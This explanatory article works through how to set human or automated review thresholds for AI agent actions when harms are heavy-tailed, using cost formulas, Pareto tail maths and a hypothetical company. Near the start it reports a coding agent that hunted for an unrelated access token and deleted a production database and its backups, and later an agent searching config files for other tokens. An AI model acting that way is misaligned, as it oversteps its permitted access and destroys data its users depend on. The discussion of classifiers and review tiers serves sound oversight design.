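# Setting review thresholds when harms from automated actions are heavy-tailed

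## Review tiers, thresholds and heavy-tailed harm

Organisations that let software or AI agents act at high volume usually let most actions run immediately and hold the rest for a reviewer. An action here is one step that an automated system proposes, such as a command, a payment or a message. Reviewing every action is too expensive, but without any review the organisation is exposed to harmful errors, so somebody has to decide which actions to hold. That decision is hardest when most errors do little harm and a few do a great deal, because months of ordinary operation then give almost no warning of how harmful the rare errors will be.

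On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage their reservations. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, had given a routine task to the agent (the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6). It was working in staging, a copy of the system where developers try things out before customers see them. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a delete command for a volume that had the same name in staging and in production, the live system. Within nine seconds, the production database and the volume's backups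 were gone.

Thirty hours later, Crane was still working to restore service. His customers had lost three months of reservations, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Railway restored the data within half an hour of its chief executive speaking to Crane. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the account. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. It also keeps its own offsite backups, whether or not a customer sets any up.

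The wording of the agent's command did not determine how much harm the deletion would do to PocketOS. If the agent had deleted the data in a way that could be undone, the company might have lost only a few minutes. The deletion actually caused a chaotic weekend. Without a recoverable copy, PocketOS would have permanently lost three months of customers' records.

An action's harm probability, p, is the chance that it causes harm if nobody stops it. Its severity, L, is what the harm costs if it happens. Because L can vary widely, as it might have for PocketOS, we also use its average, the mean severity, S. The action's expected loss is p times S, and the expected loss of a group of actions is the sum of their individual expected losses. For example, an action with a 1 in 100 chance of harm and a mean severity of $50,000 has an expected loss of $500. By this measure, a certain loss of $500 and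 a 1 in 100 chance of losing $50,000 are equally bad, but a company that one large loss would bankrupt has reason to fear the gamble more.

The catch rate, r, is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, whether the reviewer is a person or another program. The review cost, c, combines the reviewer's time, the delay, and the harmless work that the reviewer blocks by mistake, measured per action reviewed.

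In a tiered review scheme, low-tier actions run without human review and high-tier actions wait until a reviewer approves them. The scheme sorts actions using a ranking of danger that is available before they run, often a risk score that a program assigns to each proposed action. Actions that score at or above a set threshold go to review. Lowering the threshold stops more harm but requires more reviews.

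### How Claude Code sorts actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that asks the user to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier handles the approvals instead. The classifier is a second AI model that judges whether an action is dangerous. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers so that the classifier doesn't have to review all of them.

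Tier 1 consists mainly of read-only tools, such as those for reading files, searching text and navigating code. They run freely, as do specific commands that the user has chosen to always allow. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code through, because they would keep the most damaging commands from reaching the classifier. Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project directory, which also run freely because version control records the changes and the user can review them afterwards. Everything else is in tier 3 and goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, the launching of further agents, and file operations outside the project. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged.

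This sorting ranks actions by the kind of tool, not by a numerical score. Reads and in-project edits make up the low tier, and everything that goes to the classifier makes up a high tier with an automated reviewer. Reads run freely because their probability of harm is close to zero. Edits inside the project can easily be wrong, but the severity of any harm is small because a developer can roll them back.

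The PocketOS deletion was sent as a shell command, so under these rules it would have gone to the classifier. Anthropic's incident log contains a similar case, in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic lists this among the things auto mode should block, though the classifier does let some dangerous actions through. But the deletion was only possible because the agent had already come across a powerful token in a file. Opening a file with the built-in reading tool is among the most innocuous actions, so a scheme that ranks single actions by kind will rank it lowest.

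The product's documentation, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, describes the same order of decisions, with some exceptions. Writes to a small set of protected paths, including Claude Code's own configuration, go to the classifier even when the user has a rule allowing them. In an interactive session, Claude Code also asks the user about the first read outside the working directories. Auto mode is now the built-in starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so many users have this review threshold in place before they have thought about it.

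*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much of an agent's ordinary work is dangerous. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions by AI agents) that customers' systems made through its public API, and had Claude rate their risk from 1 to 10. The vast majority were rated low-risk, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The ratings are a model's guesses, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were real and which were simulations.

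### Severity with a heavy tail

Adult height is what statisticians call a thin-tailed quantity. Nobody is twice as tall as the average, and the tallest thousandth of adults account for hardly more than a thousandth of everyone's combined height. This makes the average easy to work with, because once you have measured a few hundred people, measuring one more will not change it noticeably. In a heavy-tailed quantity, the rare largest values make up much of the total. The harm from an error can easily be heavy-tailed.

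The usual model for a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. It has a minimum loss, m, and a tail index, α, and the chance that a loss L exceeds some amount x is

P(L > x) = (m/x)^α, for any x of at least m.

The tail index, α, determines how quickly larger losses become rare. If α is 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. If α is 1.1, it is only about 12.6 times less likely, and the same factor applies to each further tenfold increase. For human height, by contrast, the odds fall at an increasing rate further from the average.

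To get the mean, take the minimum, which every loss reaches, and add the area under the curve beyond it:

S = m + ∫ (m/x)^α dx, from m to infinity, = m + m/(α − 1) = α/(α − 1) × m.

This works only when α is above 1. As α falls towards 1, the denominator shrinks and the mean grows without limit. When α is 1 or below, the area is infinite, and so is the mean.

Suppose the minimum is $2,000 and α is 1.1. The mean is then 1.1/0.1 = 11 times the minimum, or $22,000, while the median is 2^(1/1.1) times the minimum, or about $3,760. This gap is the practical difficulty with heavy tails. About 93% of harms cost less than the mean, so someone reviewing past incidents would mostly find losses of a few thousand dollars and might reasonably conclude that this is what an incident costs.

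The missing money is in rare, very large losses. The share of the mean that comes from losses above x is (m/x)^(α − 1). With α at 1.1, this share shrinks very slowly as x rises, and it falls to one half only when x is 1,024 times the minimum, or about $2.05 million. Only one harm in 2,048 is that large, so half of the expected cost comes from harms that an organisation could fail to see in a thousand incidents. The distribution also keeps the same shape above any higher threshold. Among harms above $100,000, the average is again 11 times the threshold, or $1.1 million. By contrast, a person over two metres tall is probably only a few centimetres over.

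It is unclear whether 1.1 is a sensible value for the errors of automated systems. The most similar risks with measured tails are probably cyber incidents and operational losses, the banking term for losses from failed processes, staff errors and fraud. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates for both. Cyber losses have tail indices between 0.6 and 0.7. Operational losses in eight lines of banking business range from 0.7 to 1.2, and six of the eight are below 1, although only two are below it by a statistically significant margin. A value of 1.1 is rather mild by comparison, but coding agents make different kinds of errors, whose tail could be lighter or heavier than any of these.

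There is only so much money in the world, so an infinite mean loss may also seem absurd. Chen and Wang agree that losses are finite, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that cutting off the tail at a chosen bound can give misleading results. Every real action does have a cap, M, on what it can cost, either by its nature or because someone imposed a limit. Leaving out this cap is a substantial assumption when losses above $2 million contribute half of the mean.

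### A running example

This example uses a hypothetical company whose agents take about a million actions a month. All the figures are made up and stay fixed throughout.

| | Low tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per month | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Harm probability (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harmful actions per month, on average, before any review | 10 | 20 |
| Mean severity (S) | $22,000 | $50,000 |
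| Expected loss per action, before any review | $0.22 | $500 |
| Human review | None | Every action, at $5 each, with a catch rate of 80% |

Severity in the low tier follows the Pareto distribution above, with a minimum of $2,000, a tail index of 1.1 and no cap. For the high tier, only the mean is given, which is enough to calculate an expected loss. The $5 covers the full review cost, including delay and wrongly blocked work. For simplicity, the 80% applies equally to small and large harms, though a real reviewer might be better or worse at spotting large harms than small ones.

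The company's threshold looks sensible when actions are considered one at a time. An action in the high tier carries more than 2,000 times the expected loss of one in the low tier, and reviewers check the high tier. But the low tier has 500 times as many actions, and nobody checks any of them. When do many small risks together outweigh the harm that gets past the reviewers? Where should the threshold go, given what a review costs, how much it catches and how heavy the tail is? And since the company can't observe p or S directly and has to sort actions by a score, how could it find out whether the score puts the ruinous actions in the tier that gets reviewed?

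## When reviewing a single action is worth its cost

Take one action, and suppose for now that the company knows its harm probability p and its mean severity S. If the action runs without review, it costs pS on average. If a reviewer checks it first, the company pays the review cost c. The reviewer also misses a share 1 − r of harmful actions, so the average total is

c + (1 − r)pS.

Review is the cheaper choice when this is less than pS. Subtracting (1 − r)pS from both sides leaves

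c < rpS.

The right-hand side is the average loss that review prevents. Dividing by rS gives the break-even probability, c/(rS). The action should go to a reviewer when p is above this value. Below it, letting the action run and accepting the occasional harm costs less.

In the running example, a human review costs $5 and stops 80% of harmful actions. Mean severity in the low tier is $22,000, so the break-even probability of harm is 5/(0.8 × 22,000), or 1 in 3,520. The average low-tier action has a harm probability of 1 in 100,000, about 28 times lower, so the company would spend $5 to prevent about 18 cents of expected loss. In the high tier, the break-even probability is 1 in 8,000, and the average action has a harm probability of 1 in 100. Reviewing that action prevents $400 of expected loss, 80 times the cost of the review.

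The company can also use these ratios to see how wrong its estimates can be before the decision changes. If low-tier actions were ten times as likely to cause harm as it believes, reviewing the average one still wouldn't be worthwhile. But the same margin also has to cover any error in S, which is harder to estimate than the probability of harm when the tail is heavy.

To see how wrongly blocked work enters c, write w for the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay, f for the false-block rate (the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops), and b for the cost of one wrongly blocked action. An action is harmless with probability 1 − p, so

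c = w + (1 − p)fb,

which is very nearly w + fb when p is small. One way to arrive at $5 would be $3 of time and delay, plus a 2% false-block rate at $100 per blocked action. Suppose the reviewer then became stricter, blocking 10% of harmless actions and catching every harmful one. Each review would cost $13, and the break-even probability in the low tier would rise to 1 in 1,692. Strictness would make review worthwhile for fewer borderline actions, even with a perfect catch rate. In the high tier it would be a good trade, since catching the last 20% of harm there is worth $100 an action.

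This rule closely resembles the Learned Hand formula in negligence law, under which a party is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the formula to human oversight of AI and counts the time and effort of checking the system's output as part of the burden.

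If all actions are alike, the rule leads to reviewing all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives this result for a perfect reviewer and then drops the assumption that errors stay separate. When one unreviewed mistake feeds into later actions, the expected harm of an unreviewed action grows with the share a of actions that run unreviewed. The model multiplies the basic harm h by 1 + βa, where β measures how strongly errors spread. If h is below c, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is then

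a = (c − h)/(2βh),

or everything, if this comes to more than 1. In the illustration given, harm per action is a third of the review cost and the best share is 0.78, so reviewers should see about a fifth of the actions. The low tier of the running example is a long way from that. With h at $0.22, β would have to exceed about 11 before even a perfect reviewer was worth $5 for any of these actions. Spreading errors are a real reason to review more, but they would have to multiply the harm about twelvefold to matter here.

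### From Chow's rule to a cutoff for each action

The rule is much older than AI agents. In a 1957 paper on character recognition, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine reading printed characters should reject a sample for someone else to handle instead of naming the character. He returned to the problem in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) state Chow's rule in its usual modern form. A wrong answer has a cost of 1 and a rejection has a cost of c, where c < 0.5. The machine should reject whenever the probability of its best guess is 1 − c or lower, which means its chance of being wrong is at least c. This is the break-even probability c/(rS) with r and S both equal to 1. The rule assumes that every error has the same cost and that mistakes made after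 a rejection have none. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also note that the machine doesn't need the exact probability. If c is 0.2, it should accept a best guess whether its probability is 88% or 96%. Likewise, a company only has to know whether an action falls above or below 1 in 3,520, although even this can be hard to establish for a probability that small.

In medical diagnosis, missing a disease usually costs more than a false alarm. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) presents a rule that allows for such differences and tests it on medical records of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes. A small neural network gave each patient a score for diabetes, and the rule rejected scores in a middle band as too uncertain. Each rejection cost 12.5, representing the price of a further test. When a missed case cost 100 and a false alarm 50, the band ran from 0.20 to 0.25,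 and the rule rejected 15% of the diabetic patients in the test set. When both errors cost four times as much, with the same network and patients, the band ran from 0.10 to 0.90, and the rule rejected 70% of the diabetic patients.

Research on fraud detection went further and gave each case its own cost. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) assigns a fixed cost to investigating any flagged transfer, fraudulent or not, and a cost equal to the transfer's full value to any fraud that is missed. A bank should therefore flag a transfer when its fraud probability exceeds the investigation cost divided by the transfer's value. This is the threshold c/(rS) with a catch rate r of 1 and a severity S that the bank knows in advance. In the paper's example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and an investigation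 costs €10. Letting the transfer through would lose €100 on average, so the bank should flag it even though it is probably legitimate.

The cutoff for that transfer is 1%. For a transfer of €100,000 it would be 0.01%, and for one of €5 no probability of fraud would be high enough to justify an investigation. Very small frauds are common. One of the two datasets that Höppner and colleagues used contains 492 frauds among 284,807 card payments, and about a third of those frauds were for less than €1.10. If an investigation costs €10, a bank would lose money investigating one of these even if it were certain of the fraud.

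A bank can read the amount off a transfer, but a delete command like the one at PocketOS doesn't include a dollar amount. For most agent actions, both S and p have to be estimated. Höppner and colleagues stress that their cutoff requires true probabilities, because scores that only rank transfers by suspicion can't be compared with a ratio of costs.

### Reviewers who block and reviewers who redo the work

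Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version of the rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A field such as an invoice total is correct with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c, and a field is still wrong with probability r_H after review. Review pays when

q < 1 − r_H − c/L.

Since 1 − q is the harm probability p and L corresponds to S, this means p > r_H + c/S. Lonkar concludes, from a purely theoretical argument, that no single confidence cutoff suits every field.

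Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small language model that can hand a question to a larger one partway through its answer. The small model's answer is right with probability B, the larger model is right with probability q, a handover costs γ, and a wrong final answer costs L. Once the small model has finished its answer and only has to decide whether to submit it, it should hand over if B < q − γ/L. With p = 1 − B, c = γ and S = L, this becomes p > (1 − q) + c/S, which is Lonkar's condition with the larger model's error rate, 1 − q, in place of r_H.

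Both conditions have a floor that c/(rS) lacks. However large the loss, review is worthwhile only if p is higher than the reviewer's own error rate, because the reviewer redoes the work and can introduce new errors. Someone who retypes an invoice total can get a correct one wrong, and a larger model can fail on a question that the smaller one would have answered. A reviewer who can only approve or block an action can't introduce such errors, so the harm probability after review is at most p, and the break-even probability keeps falling as S rises. (Blocking can also do damage, for instance by stopping a backup, but that belongs in c.) The difference is important for rare, severe harms. If the company's reviewers rewrote each action instead of approving or blocking it, and made a harmful mistake once in 1,000 times, reviewing the average low-tier action would never be worthwhile, even if a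 harm cost a billion dollars.

Shaikh also bounds the harm from a poor estimate of B. At the threshold where handing over and finishing cost the same, the average extra cost is at most L times the average error in the estimate, so a given error can do more damage as the stakes rise. In a simulation where 30% of the small model's failures gave the same signals as its successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of questions handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the system needed more help.

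### What a biased estimate does to the threshold

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies how language models make this choice by default. A model makes a prediction, then either acts on it or escalates to a person. Escalating costs c_ℓ, acting on a wrong prediction costs c_w, and acting on a right one costs nothing. The paper's first theorem, a form of Chow's rule, is that the model should escalate when its probability of being correct is below 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 75%.

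The second theorem concerns a model whose confidence is off by a constant μ, so that when its true probability of being correct is q, its confidence is q + μ. It escalates if q + μ is below the threshold τ, or equivalently if q is below τ − μ. Overconfidence therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold by μ, and underconfidence has the same effect as raising it. Expected cost rises with the size of the bias in both directions. Overconfidence lets through predictions whose expected loss is greater than c_ℓ, and the excess grows as the effective threshold drops. Underconfidence sends people predictions that weren't worth the cost of asking.

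A bias of a tenth of a percentage point in a model's confidence hardly matters at a threshold of 75%, but it matters a lot when harms are rare and severe. The low tier's break-even probability of 1 in 3,520 corresponds to 99.97% confidence that an action is harmless. A model that was overconfident by a tenth of a point would escalate only actions with a harm probability above 1 in 779, so it would let through some actions for which a $5 review would have prevented more than $22 of expected loss. A model that was underconfident by the same amount would never report more than 99.9% confidence, so it would send all million low-tier actions to review, at a cost of $5 million a month. Real biases probably don't stay constant so close to certainty, but an estimate that is good enough for a 75% threshold may still be useless for this one.

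DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral). The four main tasks used records of human decisions: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each prompt included a hint about how reliable a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, saw it again, and then chose to act or escalate. The hint's reliability varied between conditions, each with 250 scenarios. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, and called this its implicit threshold.

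The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which by this estimate would escalate more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Thresholds did not rise or fall consistently with model size. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%, but in the Qwen family the larger model had the higher threshold, at 81% against 56%. Nobody had told the models how bad an error would be, so none of these values is wrong in itself. But a threshold of 53% is right when an error is about twice as bad as an escalation, and 91% is right when it is about eleven times as bad. In the low tier of the running example, reviewing a dangerous action prevents harm equal to the cost of 3,520 reviews.

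DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints, so that a model's escalation rate reflected only its own belief about its accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated, with an average self-estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%. In individual conditions, though, its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. An organisation that checked only the average would have missed that the effective threshold was far too strict for some decisions and far too lax for others.

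Telling the models the penalty for errors helped mostly when they also reasoned at length. With an error penalized four times as heavily as an escalation, the smaller Qwen model made the right choice 62.0% of the time at baseline, 63.9% when told the penalty, 61.9% when allowed to reason at length, and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1%. Fine-tuning the small Qwen model on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint and compared the two penalties brought it close to 100%, including on the film task, which was not in the training data.

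That last result is weaker than it looks because the hint supplied the probability. Without the hint, the fine-tuned model generated an accuracy figure with no basis, typically between 75% and 85%, and the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The share fell to between 48% and 68% when an error counted as much as four escalations, which made the decision depend on the exact figure. The training taught the model to weigh errors against escalations, which is easier than estimating the probability. All the tasks were yes-or-no predictions with fixed, known penalties, and the highest weight in training was 50 escalations per error, far below what severe harms would call for.

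### The best threshold on a score

In practice, the company has only a risk score to go by, and has to choose a threshold t. Let g(s) be the average expected loss of actions with score s, and let n(s) be how many such actions there are per month. The total monthly cost is

C(t) = ∫ g(s) n(s) ds + ∫ [c + (1 − r) g(s)] n(s) ds, where the first integral covers scores below t and the second covers scores of t and above.

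Raising t slightly releases the actions right at the threshold. For each of them the company saves c and takes on r g(t) of extra expected loss, so the slope of the total cost is

C′(t) = n(t) [r g(t) − c].

The cost is lowest where r g(t) = c, so reviewing an action right at the threshold saves exactly what the review costs. In the running example, that action has an expected loss of 5/0.8, or $6.25. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) takes a similar approach for AI agents, using a score from 0 to 100 and a threshold that minimises expected cost instead of classification errors. However, it also lets the reviewer's reliability fall as the workload grows.

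The company's threshold could be in the wrong place even though the averages for the two tiers, $0.22 and $500, are on the correct sides of $6.25. Suppose a thousand of the million low-tier actions sit just under the threshold with an expected loss of $20 each. They would add only two cents to the tier's average, too little for anyone to notice. Reviewing them would cost $5,000 a month and prevent $16,000 of expected loss.

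The derivation also requires g(s) to rise with s. If it does, total cost falls as the threshold rises until g reaches $6.25, then increases, so there is only one best threshold. If g falls as the score rises, the point where r g(t) = c can be the most expensive threshold instead of the cheapest. If g goes up and down, the actions worth reviewing lie in several separate ranges of the score, which no single threshold can pick out. Lonkar similarly notes that requiring more confidence always reduces the number of items that skip review, but need not reduce the average loss among them unless confidence is suitably related to loss.

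Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, call a score "proper" if it puts cases in the same order as their expected loss. The score doesn't have to be a dollar amount or a probability, as long as the company can work out which score corresponds to $6.25. They also prove that the same ordering is best for an organisation that can't put a price on review. It may want to review as little as possible while keeping the average loss on unreviewed cases below a target, or to minimise that loss with a fixed number of reviews. Either way, it should review cases in descending order of expected loss. A company that can do 2,000 reviews a month can therefore use the same ranking without knowing c.

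Ranking actions by harm probability alone will usually fail this condition when severities differ. A separate example has the same $5 review and 80% catch rate, with 1,000 messages and 100 deletions. Each message has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 harm, so its expected loss is $0.50. Each deletion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $500,000 harm, so its expected loss is $50. Only the deletions are worth reviewing, but the messages are a hundred times as likely to cause harm, so any probability cutoff low enough to send the deletions to review also sends the messages.

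| Actions reviewed | Probability cutoff that produces this | Cost of reviews | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 1 in 100 | $0 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| Messages only | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $5,100 | $10,100 |
| Both | Below 1 in 10,000 | $5,500 | $1,100 | $6,600 |
| Deletions only | No cutoff does | $500 | $1,500 | $2,000 |

If the company uses a single probability cutoff, its best option is to review nothing, which costs nearly three times as much as the right policy. It can fix this by ranking actions by probability times severity, or by giving each kind of action its own cutoff at c/(rS), which would be 1 in 8 for the messages and 1 in 80,000 for the deletions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also recommends separate cutoffs for different classes, but its reason is that Chow's rule stops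 being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors.

Practitioners often account for severity by adding conditions. The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends an action to a person if the agent's chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend on its own. This rule would flag the deletions in the table, provided they can't be undone. It would also flag all 1,000 messages, because nobody can unsend an email, and the company would again pay $6,600.

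## Adding up the losses from actions that no one reviews

Taken one at a time, the company's low-tier actions are too safe to be worth a $5 review. Taken together, they can still cost more than everything that slips past the reviewers in the high tier. With N for the number of actions in a tier each month, the low tier dominates when

N_low × p_low × S_low > (1 − r) × N_high × p_high × S_high.

The left side is the low tier's whole expected loss, since no reviewer stops any of it. The right side is the high tier's expected loss after reviewers catch a share r of it. In the running example, the low tier's expected loss is 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × $22,000, or $220,000 a month. Review reduces the high tier's expected loss from $1 million a month to $200,000, so the low tier accounts for 52% of the remaining $420,000.

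As reviewers improve, a larger share of the remaining loss comes from the low tier, which no one reviews. At a catch rate below 78%, most of the remaining loss would come from the high tier. At 95%, the high tier would lose only $50,000, and the low tier would make up 81% of the total.

The lead is narrow in this example. The order would reverse if low-tier harms cost $19,800 on average instead of $22,000, and no company could measure the mean of such a heavy-tailed quantity to within 10%.

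### Why the low tier looks cheap

The company would have trouble seeing any of this in its own accounts. The table splits the low tier's ten monthly harms by size, using the Pareto distribution from the running example.

| Cost of the harm | How often it happens | Share of the tier's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 to $10,000 | 8.3 times a month | 15% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 1.6 times a month | 18% |
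| $100,000 to $1 million | About once in eight months | 14% |
| Above $1 million | About once in eight years | 54% |

In roughly seven months out of eight, no low-tier harm costs more than $100,000, and the tier's average total in those months is about $71,000. Over a longer stretch without any harm above $1 million, the average is about $102,000 a month, half of what the high tier costs. The company has about two chances in three of going three years without such a harm. Someone comparing the tiers on three years of records would then probably decide that the high tier was the bigger problem. (The high tier's $200,000 is also an average, so its ordinary months may look too cheap as well.)

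### One big jump

When losses are heavy-tailed, an extreme total usually comes from one extreme loss, with the rest close to normal. Probabilists call this the principle of one big jump. A thin-tailed total, by contrast, is usually high because many of its parts are a little high. For example, if two people's heights add up to more than four metres, both are probably around two metres tall.

The low tier shows why. There are two simple ways for its harms to cost more than $2 million in one month: a single harm above $2 million, or two harms above $1 million each. A single harm above $2 million has a chance of about 1 in 200 in any given month. For two harms above $1 million, the company needs an event with a monthly chance of about 1 in 93 to happen twice, and the probability of that is about 1 in 17,000. The single large harm is therefore 87 times as likely. Other combinations add a little,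 but their share shrinks as the total in question grows. For n independent Pareto losses and a large enough amount x,

P(total > x) ≈ P(largest loss > x) ≈ n(m/x)^α.

A disastrous year in the low tier will therefore probably look like an ordinary year plus one very harmful event, rather than a series of worsening months.

The same formula shows that spreading exposure does little to reduce the chance of an extreme loss when the tail index is close to 1. Suppose a company divides each task among ten independent agents, so that each error causes a tenth of the loss but there are ten times as many chances of one. An error then has to be ten times as large, relative to its usual size, to produce the same extreme loss. With a tail index of 1.1, that is 12.6 times less likely, so the chance of an extreme loss falls only to 10/12.6, or 79%, of what it was. With a tail index of 2, it would fall to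 a tenth.

At a tail index of 1, the two effects cancel, and below 1, dividing the work makes extreme losses more likely. At 0.65, in the middle of the published range for cyber losses, dividing the work would more than double that chance. Chen and Wang describe a stronger result for independent Pareto losses with a tail index of 1 or less. The divided exposure is at least as likely as the undivided one to exceed any given amount, extreme or not, so anyone who prefers smaller losses should leave it undivided.

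### A large total is not a case for reviewing everything

The case for reviewing more actions in a tier depends on how much loss one more review would prevent, not on the tier's share of the expected loss. The low tier has most of the expected loss, but reviewing all million of its actions would cost $5 million a month and prevent 80% of $220,000, or $176,000. Each $5 review would prevent an average of 18 cents in losses, so the company would spend $28 for each dollar it saved.

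The total does justify looking for a cheaper way to reduce it. One option is to have people review only the riskiest 1% of the tier, which would take 10,000 reviews a month and cost $50,000. If those actions hold a share k of the tier's expected loss, the reviews prevent k × $176,000, so they pay for themselves when k is above about 28%. If the riskiest 1% held half of the expected loss, the company would come out $38,000 ahead. Even with a perfect ranking, the company could not justify reviewing more than 35,200 low-tier actions a month, because the reviews would then cost more than the tier's entire expected loss.

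Whether 1% of the actions can hold 28% of the risk depends on the score. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, built a risk score for AI agents as part of a scheme for insuring them. They rate each action on five properties, including how irreversible it is and how much it could affect, and combine the ratings into one score for the whole run. On 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents, the score had an AUC of 0.637, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen bad run above a randomly chosen good one 63.7% of the time. A neural network trained on the raw sequences of tool calls reached only 0.676.

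A score that weak would not be enough. If harmful and harmless actions had bell-shaped score distributions of equal spread, and severity were unrelated to the score, an AUC of 0.637 would put only about 3% of the tier's risk in the highest-scoring 1% of actions. Putting 28% there would take an AUC of about 0.89. But the study scored whole runs, and a ranking by expected loss can also use what the company knows about severity. When Xu and colleagues combined their score with the value of the customer's assets, and intervened only where the expected saving exceeded the cost, the average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72% on 1,000 real runs. They assigned those losses by rule, because no claims history exists for AI agents.

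The other candidate is an automated check on every low-tier action. Suppose the check costs $0.02 per action and each false block costs $5. Suppose also that it misses 17% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, the error rates Anthropic reported for Claude Code's auto-mode classifier.

| Option for the low tier | Monthly cost | Expected loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
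| No check | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Human review of every action | $5,000,000 | $176,000 | −$4,824,000 |
| Human review of the riskiest 1%, if it holds half of the risk | $50,000 | $88,000 | $38,000 |
| Automated check of every action | $40,000 | $182,600 | $142,600 |

Running the automated check accounts for half of its $40,000 cost, and about 4,000 false blocks account for the other half. The ordinary break-even rule still applies, with c at about 4 cents per action and r, the catch rate, at 83%. The break-even probability falls from 1 in 3,520 to about 1 in 457,000, and the average low-tier action's probability of harm is well above that. The check would also leave only $37,400 of expected loss in the tier, too little to justify human review at scale. Reviewing 1% of the tier's actions by hand would cost $50,000, which is more than it could save even if those actions held all the remaining risk.

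The result depends heavily on the cost of a false block. A cost of $5 might be right if a blocked agent can find another route or get a quick approval. If each false block cost $100, the 4,000 false blocks would cost $400,000 a month, and the company would be $237,400 worse off with the check than without it. The check breaks even at about $41 per false block. The result is much less sensitive to the catch rate. At $5 per false block, the check pays for itself as long as it prevents 18% of the expected loss, though a check that catches 83% of harmful actions could conceivably fall below that if it missed the most expensive ones.

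### Why volume alone doesn't move the threshold

Suppose the company grows and takes ten times as many actions of every kind. Losses from the low tier rise to $2.2 million a month, but reviewing the whole tier would now cost $50 million and prevent $1.76 million of those losses. Preventing each dollar of loss still costs $28, so the larger total is not a reason to lower the threshold.

The same result follows in general from the slope of the total cost, n(t)[r g(t) − c]. The number of actions at the threshold, n(t), multiplies both the saving from review and its cost. A larger n(t) therefore makes a badly placed threshold more expensive, but the best threshold is still where r g(t) = c, at an expected loss of $6.25 per action. This holds even if only the low tier grows. With four million low-tier actions, that tier would carry 81% of the remaining loss, and the threshold should still stay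 where it is.

Volume does affect other decisions. An automated check that nets $142,600 a month on a million actions would net less than $3,000 on 20,000, which might not cover the work of building and maintaining it. Reviewers also have limited time, so more actions can force the threshold up. At ten times the volume, the company should expect a harm above $1 million from the low tier about every nine months instead of every eight years. If one such harm could bankrupt the company, minimising the average cost is no longer enough.

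All of this assumes that each action's expected loss doesn't depend on how many others run. This assumption fails when errors cause later errors, and when one fault affects many actions at once.

### Errors that feed later errors

An agent that writes a wrong figure into a spreadsheet may cause no harm until other agents use it. In the model of spreading errors from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the average cost per action when a share a runs unreviewed is

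T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

with h for the basic harm and β for the strength of the spread, as before. The best share comes from setting the slope to zero:

−c + h(1 + 2βa) = 0, which gives a = (c − h)/(2βh).

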